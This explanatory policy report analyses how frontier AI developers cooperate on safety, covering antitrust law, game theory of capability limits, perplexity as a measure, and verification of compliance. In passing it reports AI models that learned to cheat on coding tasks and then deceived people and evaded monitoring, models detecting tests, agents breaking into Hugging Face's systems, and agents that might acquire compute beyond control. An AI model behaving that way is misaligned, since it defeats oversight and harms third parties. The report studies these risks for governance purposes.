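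The sharing arrangement at first covered only Forum members, which left out xAI and every Chinese developer. The Forum planned to extend it to other frontier companies on a trial basis.

### Tests and promises involving governments

Government institutes have tried to standardize testing methods, which differ from tester to tester. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

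The network ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The first used an open-weight model from Meta, which let several institutes run it and compare results. The second tested models in ten languages, and the third tested whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The institutes wanted to learn how differences in method change results. The exercises did not certify any model as safe, and no release depended on them.

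In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made the White House a more specific promise, signing a four-point plan that included independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These deadlines are an advance on the 2025 exercise because anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but they do not settle what a model must do to pass an audit.

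The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says their model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the industry, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Without that supervision or a law behind it, an AI body could discipline only companies that had chosen to join.

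The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November 2026, is wider and weaker. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers start from the view that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone, and they promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

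The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the Paris Call contains no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a company decide that a particular model needs no outside test. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call is as vague as the 1962 space agreement that disappointed NASA, but a government could still use it as the starting point for a more exact agreement.

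### A joint warning that withheld the methods

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint warning about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet messages and payments secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some methods now in use. The statement, published by Anthropic (2026), did not name the methods or explain how to attack them. The companies also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries.

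Both companies first consulted the American government about what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries in a 2 December announcement, in which the National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer standards use different mathematics, designed to resist attack by quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new standards. Both plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

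The joint statement was partly meant to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) read the statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse, even though the companies wanted everyone to move faster.

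In December the two companies could point to a particular weakness and an existing remedy, so their warning was more specific than the open letter they had signed with more than 100 others in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the signatories of that letter told hospitals, water plants and other organisations that they had only months to prepare for attacks using AI.

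Lunney had to give Bushuyev exact figures for the jammed alignment pin because the Soviet engineers could not judge the fault or agree to a repair without them. The cryptography warning could leave out the technical details because users of old encryption, such as banks, can replace it without knowing how someone might break it. Those details would also greatly help an attacker.

The public had to take much of this on trust. Two companies reporting similar discoveries is better evidence than one, but both sell AI models and benefit from a reputation for powerful ones. After a briefing from the American government, Britain's cybersecurity agency, a more independent source, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

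Keeping the weaknesses secret will probably help for only a limited time. If two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. The two companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their models so that customers cannot use the models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

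The two companies had good reasons to cooperate, since both depend on the same encryption and neither would have gained customers by publishing an attack on it. They could also coordinate through the government, so they may not have had to explain their methods to each other. Cooperation would be harder if a weakness affected only one company's product, because its rival might benefit from the bad publicity.

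### What competition law allows

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, so competition law limits the agreements they may make with each other. Lunney and Bushuyev did not face this constraint because they were carrying out an agreement between two governments.

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal whatever the companies' reasons, and judge most other kinds of cooperation by their effects. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts those that improve products or technology and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided they restrict competition no more than necessary and do not eliminate it. Companies that break these rules can face triple damages in American courts, or a European fine of up to 10 per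 cent of their worldwide turnover.

These rules leave plenty of room for exchanges about safety:

| Exchange between competitors | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| A warning about a jailbreak or a break-in | Usually lawful if it sticks to technical details |
| Tests of each other's public models, with published results | Usually lawful, since customers learn the results too |
| A voluntary safety standard | Usually lawful if other companies can take part and use it |
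| Private discussion of future prices or launch plans | May count as collusion in itself |
| A promise to delay a model or limit what it can do | Risky, even if the companies' reason is safety |

A European case about diesel cars shows how regulators can distinguish acceptable technical cooperation from collusion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. All three could clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required, but they agreed not to compete to do so, partly by agreeing on the size of the tanks that held the cleaning fluid. The Commission did not object to them standardising the neck through which drivers refilled the tank. The filler neck was an interface, like the docking ring, whereas the limits on tank size affected how good a product each company would offer.

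American courts are also sceptical of the argument that competition itself is dangerous. A society of professional engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An AI company would be making a similar argument if it defended an agreement with rivals to slow releases on the grounds that racing makes everyone careless. The ruling is a serious obstacle to proposals such as OpenAI's, in November 2026, that developers agree on limits to AI capability.

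Some antitrust exemptions already exist, but none was written for AI safety. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats, but not when they exchange information about prices, customers or future competitive plans. The act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it temporarily the following month. It would probably cover a warning about hackers trying to steal model weights. A finding that a model can help design a biological virus does not obviously count as information about a cyber threat, although the Forum's members have agreed to share findings of that kind.

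Another American law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, lets companies register joint research and standards work. Registration limits the damages they might have to pay but does not exempt the work from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The EU automatically exempts some joint research, but only if the competitors' combined market share is at most 25 per cent, which the leading AI developers together might well exceed. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the EU appears to have adopted a general exemption for AI safety.

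The argument for clearer legal protection is that lawyers tend to advise caution when the rules are unclear, and a warning delayed by a month may be useless. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum said that legal ambiguity can undermine sharing and called for clearer frameworks and protections. The Forum already has legal arrangements to keep its exchanges within antitrust law, but a company outside it may have nothing similar.

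Opponents can reply that most useful warnings are already lawful, and that an exemption would mainly help the largest companies. Six developers that meet to discuss dangers could start discussing launch dates, or write a safety standard that only they can afford to meet. Model copying is an awkward case. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* describes leading developers cooperating against distillation. Stopping people who use false accounts to collect a model's output is a security measure, but distillation also produces cheaper models, so the same cooperation may protect the developers from price competition.

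An exemption for technical warnings, worded like the 2015 act and extended to biological and other dangers, would carry little risk and remove some doubt. It would not cover an agreement to delay a dangerous model. Companies most need legal protection for that kind of agreement, but customers also have the most to lose from it if safety is only a pretext. To protect such an agreement, a government would have to approve it and supervise how the companies carried it out. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no such supervision.

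## Agreeing on a limit to AI capability: incentives and measurement

In the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed that competing developers agree to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" (superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability). They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

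Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the essay's two principles. The limits should change over time, and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each one. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people themselves became more capable. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this.

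They pointed to perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that the many techniques used in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's figures, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

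Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's figures in return. He wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. He called the measure "an excellent research tool" but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete scheme would have to make up for.

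The two companies therefore disagree more about how to measure a limit than about whether to have one. Downes, who writes about learning technology, called OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His complaint has some merit, because a developer that judges its own safeguards can decide they are good enough whenever it reaches the limit.

### Matching a ring and keeping a promise

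Two classic papers on international cooperation help explain why a capability limit is harder to agree on than a docking ring. Arthur Stein's *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) distinguishes situations where both parties want to avoid the same bad outcome from those where each is tempted to cheat. Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) examines how this difference affects agreements between states.

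Docking is a coordination problem. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to the American side and the second is its value to the Soviet side. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

| | Soviet ring matches the drawings | Soviet ring does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **American ring matches the drawings** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **American ring does not match** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

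If one side builds to the drawings, the other gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and nothing by doing anything else, so neither needs the threat of a penalty to comply. Stein calls such an agreement self-enforcing.

Coordination can still involve hard bargaining over which design to match. Suppose that three guides had been worth 3 to the Soviets and 2 to the Americans, and that four guides had been worth 2 to the Soviets and 3 to the Americans. Both sides would rather have agreed on either number than failed to dock, but each would have pressed for the number it preferred. Snidal stresses this kind of dispute. The dispute in 1971 was mild because, as Johnson wrote, the Americans had little invested in their version.

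A promise to stay below a capability limit has a different structure. Take two companies, A and B, with A's result first:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks the limit** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it, because A then has the better model and wins customers. If B breaks the limit, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the limit whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both break it and get 2 when they could have had 3. Stein uses the term "collaboration" for agreements that address this problem, known as the prisoner's dilemma, and argues that they have to specify what counts as cheating and enable each party to notice it.

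A penalty can change the result. Let *p* be the probability that others detect a breach, and *L* the loss that the breaker then suffers. If B keeps the limit, A can expect 4 − *pL* from breaking it, so keeping it is better when:

3 > 4 − *pL*, or *pL* > 1

The condition is the same if B breaks the limit, because A then compares 1 with 2 − *pL*. With a penalty of 2, the chance of detection must be above 50 per cent. With a penalty of 1.25, it must be above 80 per cent, and with a penalty below 1, even certain detection is not enough. A penalty of 10 would work with any chance of detection above 10 per cent, but only if the company believed somebody would impose it.

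OpenAI cannot fine Anthropic, so a large penalty would probably have to come from a government. Government approval would also reduce the risk that a joint promise to hold back products breaks competition law.

The companies can impose one penalty themselves, which is to stop keeping the limit. If B discovers that A has breached the limit and abandons it for the next two rounds of model development, A gets 2 instead of 3 in each round, a total loss of 2. This works only if there are later rounds that A cares about. It would do little to deter a company that expected one breach to put it permanently ahead, for instance because the new model could speed up the company's research.

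### When breaking the limit also harms the breaker

The second table leaves out danger. Suppose that a model beyond the limit might escape its developer's control, and that this possibility costs both companies 2 as soon as either of them builds one. Subtracting 2 from every result in which somebody breaks the limit gives:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
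| **A breaks the limit** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the limit, A now does better by keeping it too, since 3 is more than 2. But if B breaks it, A is still better off breaking it, because the danger has arrived anyway and A would also lose its customers if it alone kept the limit. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company wants to keep the limit if it trusts the other to do so.

The necessary amount of trust can be calculated. Breaking the limit always gains a company 1 in competition. It costs the company the shared harm, *D*, only if nobody else would have caused that harm. If *Q* is the probability that everybody else keeps the limit, keeping it pays when:

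*DQ* > 1

If the harm is 2, each company will keep the limit only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to keep it too. Such a company needs reassurance more than a threat, and inspections would help because each side could use them to prove that it was complying.

Altman and Brockman's essay places AI in this third table, at least for systems far beyond human ability. They wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one that reliably pursues what people intend, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Pachocki worries about the nearer future. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds the strongest version of this view and wants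 an international halt.

Others reject the view that a more capable model would be a catastrophe for its maker. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits the second table, in which the party that breaks the limit gains from doing so. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view for a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control, so they see little reason to expect such a catastrophe from one more capable model.

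A company that believes in the danger may still cross the limit if it thinks itself more careful than its rivals, because it may conclude that the harm will be smaller if it crosses first. If every company reasons this way, they can all fear the same outcome and still race towards it. OpenAI's essay acknowledges that restraint also faces pressure from commercial competition, which drives progress, and from governments, which increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security.

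### How perplexity works

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. At every point in a text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next gives the probability of the whole text, *P*. For a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = *P*^(−1/*N*)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better. Researchers often give the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, −(1/*N*) × ln *P*, and call it the loss. The pretraining loss is the loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text.

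Perplexity depends on how the model divides the text into tokens. The phrase "docking ring" takes up 12 bytes of computer storage, one for each letter and one for the space. Suppose that two models both give it a probability of 1/64, but one cuts it into two tokens and the other into three:

- "docking" and " ring": 64^(1/2) = 8
- "dock", "ing" and " ring": 64^(1/3) = 4

The second model appears to be twice as good, although both predicted the phrase equally well. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* makes the same point, noting that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the size of its vocabulary of tokens. The remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model. A probability of 1/64 is equal to 6 bits of information, because 64 is 2 to the power of 6:

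6 bits ÷ 12 bytes = 0.5 bits per byte

Both models score 0.5. This correction may already matter for OpenAI's figures, because the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the published chart does not adjust for this change.

### Choosing the text

Bits per byte allow a fair comparison only if every developer tests its models on the same text. Even then, a single score on a mixed collection does not show where a model is strong, so *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 546 separate kinds of text. A model that got better at biology and worse at poetry could keep the same average, even though the improvement in biology would concern a safety regulator.

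OpenAI measured its models on part of its own codebase, which it deliberately keeps out of the training data. According to a Weights & Biases account of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, private text has an advantage over public tests because training data covers so much of the internet that it often includes the public questions or close variants, and models then get credit for remembering the answers.

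However, Anthropic cannot repeat the measurement without OpenAI's code. If the companies published a common test text, it would soon end up in somebody's training data. They could give a secret text to a neutral body, but that body would need access to every company's unreleased models.

If test text leaks into a model's training data, it lowers the model's loss on the test, so the model looks more capable than it is and reaches the limit early. Leakage would not help a company evade the limit, so a company that wanted to stay under it would have good reason to keep the test text out of its training data. Leakage would mainly cause disputes, because a company over the limit could blame leaked text and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was right.

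Pachocki's figures have already raised questions of this kind. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which measures AI capabilities. Across 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the acceleration came from the way OpenAI measured the loss. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI admits that it had little test text.

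If the acceleration is real, evolving limits would need frequent decisions. Suppose that the companies set a limit 0.05 below the loss of today's best model:

- at the earlier pace: 0.05 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 2.3 years
- at the pace since February: 0.05 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.32 years, or just under four months

The companies would have less than four months to agree on the safeguards the next step required and build them. The Apollo–Soyuz engineers took about five months just to get from a rough concept of the docking ring to four sheets of drawings.

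### Ability that the loss does not measure

Kaplan's main objection is that the pretraining loss cannot reflect what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, because a developer measures the loss before that stage begins. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets a reward when it succeeds.

OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"; 凤凰网, 2026) reports the scores Kaplan gave them on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The loss figures come from 极客慢生活's column *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* ("Why can't pretraining loss prevent the misalignment risk from reinforcement learning?"; 2026).

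| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had set a limit at a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have crossed it and o3 would not have, although o3 was the more capable model. Anthropic found the same pattern in three versions of its Claude Sonnet model, from 3.5 to 3.7. According to 极客慢生活, the models' capability scores rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

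Anthropic designed the index behind these scores, and a different mix of tests might narrow the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5. But the longer history also supports Kaplan. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between them.

Tools create a similar gap between pretraining loss and capability. A model that can browse the web and run code can do far more than the same model working alone, but its pretraining loss is the same. A thousand copies working as a team can also do more than one copy, again with the same loss.

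Pachocki has two reasonable replies. First, he never proposed relying on loss alone. Kaplan himself reports that the proposal was for limits based on loss "and other measurements". Second, pretraining has mattered more since early 2026. According to figures in Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2 in pretraining, and an unreleased OpenAI model is further ahead still. A loss limit would therefore have held back more of this year's progress than of the progress made between 2023 and 2025.

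### Making the score look worse

A company under a capability limit would want its model to look weak. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan wrote that a developer could easily achieve this by changing its training method so that the loss got worse without the model becoming less capable, and that this would cost almost nothing. For instance, a company tested on computer code could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it in the next stage.

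Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A model rewarded for passing a test may learn to cheat on it. 极客慢生活 describes research Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in situations they had not been trained on. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

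This objection is serious for a limit on loss alone but weaker for a package of limits, because a measure of the finished model's abilities would include the gains from extra reinforcement learning. Kaplan suggests three measures in addition to loss: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. But companies can manipulate capability tests too, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

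Even an accurate limit on capability could leave labs free to continue their research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could spend the time at a limit finding better ways to train models. When the limit rose, they might jump well past the old level in one step. The pause would give safety researchers more time, but it would also make the next increase in capability larger.

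Some researchers propose limiting the inputs to AI research rather than its results. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the compute that companies use to make models more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest on safety. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape the restriction, so they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that cuts the share of its compute going to capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it wants to track three things: the use of compute, AI's share of research work, and the oversight of AI agents.

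Compute also has a weakness as a measure, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason. If a company halves the compute needed for a given result, a limit on compute allows twice as much progress, while a limit on loss does not change.

The choice of measure also favors some companies over others. A limit on pretraining loss would first constrain the company with the strongest pretraining, and a limit on finished models would first constrain the one that gained most from reinforcement learning. Even developers who sincerely wanted a limit would have reason to argue for the measure on which they were behind.

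### A latch and a loss figure

The Apollo–Soyuz engineers never had to ask whether a docking ring's diameter was a good indicator of fit, because having compatible diameters was part of what it meant for two rings to fit. The first joint test would have revealed a false figure.

They could also give a physical reason for their limits, such as the Soyuz launch shroud that capped the width of the mechanism.

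Nobody can yet derive a loss limit in this way. When OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If one company proposed a limit of 0.80 and another 0.75, neither could show that a dangerous ability would appear between the two figures. Developers could still choose a number as a precaution, as governments do with speed limits, but they would have to negotiate it because they could not calculate it.

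Loss has the advantage of being a single continuous number. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, who called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around. Loss can show that a developer is moving unusually fast, but not what its next model will be able to do, so it is better suited to triggering a closer examination than to serving as the limit itself.

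### More than two developers

Only two parties had to keep the Apollo–Soyuz agreement. A capability limit would need at least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and probably Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Snidal argued that extra participants make an established convention more stable, and this has happened with the Model Context Protocol. But he argued that they usually make it harder to sustain a promise that everyone is tempted to break.

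The formula *DQ* > 1 shows how quickly trust can run out. Suppose that the shared harm is 2 and that each other company has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the limit, independently of the rest:

- with one other company: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so keeping the limit pays
- with nine other companies: 2 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.77, so breaking it pays

Each company in the second case is as trustworthy as the one in the first, but at least one of the nine will probably break the limit. The tenth would have reason to hold back only if each of the others were at least about 93 per cent reliable. In practice the companies would watch and influence one another, so their choices would not be independent, and a single public breach might end the agreement.

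Developers that don't sign the agreement are even harder to deal with, because they haven't promised to stay within the limit. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open-weight ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. A developer several months behind could exceed the limit while the signers stayed at it, and if it published its weights, everyone who downloaded them would gain the same capability.

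Open weights also make a loss limit less effective. A developer could publish a model with a loss safely above the limit, and somebody else could then train it further with reinforcement learning. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much this can add to a model's capability without changing its pretraining loss. The original developer would have kept to the limit, and the person who trained the model further might not know the limit exists.

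An agreement that only some developers signed could still delay dangerous capabilities. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that few organisations can do it, and the signers would probably include those closest to the dangerous level. Companies that are behind learn from the leaders, and some train on the output of the leaders' models, so slowing the leaders might slow the rest. The delay would last about as long as the signers' lead, plus any time the followers lost by having less to copy. After that, the signers would have to persuade the followers to join, get governments to restrain them, or give up the limit.

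### Harm to people outside the agreement

If the docking latches had failed in July 1975, two cosmonauts and three astronauts would have been in danger. Each government was risking its own crew and reputation, so it had strong reasons to get the latches right even if it cared nothing about the other side.

An AI developer can create risks for people who have no part in its decisions. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios also describes an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond anyone's control. Most of the people such agents might defraud or attack would have no connection to the company that trained them.

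This weakens the reassuring result of the third table, in which the breaker suffers too. Suppose a rival is certain to keep the limit, and a company that breaks it gains 1 unit but does 20 units of harm in total. If the company bears a tenth of that harm, it would lose 2, more than it gains, so it keeps the limit. If it bears only a fiftieth, it would lose 0.4, so it breaks the limit, although the total harm is still 20.

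Developers bear some of the harm from accidents. For example, the pause in training after the Hugging Face attack delayed OpenAI's work. If AI escaped human control, its makers would suffer along with everyone else. But companies that consider only their own share of the harm from smaller accidents will tend to agree on a looser limit than the people exposed to those accidents would choose, and full compliance would not close that gap. A law that made developers pay for the damage they cause to others would bring the companies' limit closer to the one those people would choose, though no company could pay for the loss of control that Altman and Brockman describe.

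## Checking whether a rival AI developer complies

A penalty deters a developer from breaking a capability limit only if others are likely to detect the breach. NASA could tolerate misleading Soviet answers about Salyut 2, but a company or government relying on a capability limit would need true answers about its rivals' models.

Two surveys from July 2025 examine how governments could verify compliance with international agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of checks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which agreements governments could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. Companies could use many of the same methods.

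### Chips, jobs, models and weights

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of another survey lists three things an inspector would want to know: where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. To check a limit on capability, the inspector would also need to know who holds the weights and whether the model a developer tested is the one it deployed.

Compute leaves the clearest physical traces. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Harack and colleagues focus on chips because data and algorithms are much harder to control.

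A building full of AI chips looks the same from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The two kinds of work differ in how the chips draw power and exchange data, but an inspector usually needs equipment close to the chips to detect the difference.

Comparing hashes would show whether the tested and deployed model files are identical, but the inspector would also have to know which file the chips were running. Baker and colleagues point out that testing the products on sale would miss models a developer uses only in private, and the strongest models at the leading companies are often unreleased.

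Storing a model's weights leaves almost no trace. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. An inspector can confirm that a copy exists in a particular data centre but cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere.

A developer that meant to cheat would look for the weakest check. Suppose inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a breach in a known data centre and a 10 per cent chance of finding a hidden one. The developer would use the hidden one, so the real chance of detection would be 10 per cent. The penalty of 2 used earlier deters cheating only if that chance is above 50 per cent, so the agreement would fail despite its excellent checks on known sites.

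The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it can establish | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Roughly how much compute a developer has | Purchases and sites | Usable, with gaps |
| Remote observation | Where large data centres are | Little | Usable |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the chips on site match the declaration | Layout, suppliers and security | Usable, given access |
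| Re-running sampled jobs | Whether the developer described its work truthfully | Code, data and weights, unless a secure facility does the check | Not ready at full scale |
| Network monitoring | Whether declared work accounts for the traffic | Little, if only hashes leave the site | Detailed designs |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip is doing what its owner declared | When the chip is busy | Tests on single chips |
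| Security features on chips | What each chip ran | Potentially a great deal | In use, but not secure enough for rival states |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possibly any kind of breach | Whatever the staff know | Could start soon |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Chip accounting starts with sales records and serial numbers. An inspector adds up the chips a developer has bought and compares the total with the number it declares. But the records can be badly incomplete. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. Those chips provide as much compute as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026, and they far outnumber the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues set as their threshold for large-scale work.

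American policymakers are increasingly interested in checking where chips are after the sale. One way is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a computer at a known place. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away:

(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km

This could reveal that a chip sold to a company in one country was now in another, but it would not show what the chip was being used for there.

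Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction without anyone's permission, and power supply records can suggest its size. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers, because a data centre's location reveals little about its use. Images would help even less if developers learned to train one model across many smaller sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will, so their proposals cover both small and large data centres.

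Inspectors who visited a site could count the chips and see how the owner had connected them. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods for lessons about AI. Site visits can establish less about chips than about uranium, because a uranium sample shows its level of enrichment, while the same chip can do a permitted job in the morning and a forbidden one in the afternoon.

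### Checking a sample of declared jobs

An inspector could ask the developer to record every job its chips run and hand over a hash of each record at the time. The hash reveals almost nothing about the job, but it will no longer match if the developer later changes the record. To check past use, the inspector picks some records at random. For each one, the developer sends the original data to a secure facility, which reruns the job and compares the results.

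If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose that the developer has misdescribed 1 per cent of its jobs:

- with 100 checks: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent
- with 300 checks: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The total number of jobs hardly matters if it is large, so 300 checks work about as well for a million jobs as for a hundred thousand. Smaller violations need more checks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would detect a misreporting rate of 0.1 per cent with 96 per cent confidence.

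An inspector is much more likely to find a forbidden frontier training run by sampling chip-hours than by sampling jobs, because such a run occupies many chips for a long time. If the run were hidden among a million small jobs, 300 random jobs would include it only 0.03 per cent of the time. But if it used 1 per cent of the data centre's chip-hours, 300 random chip-hours would include part of it 95 per cent of the time.

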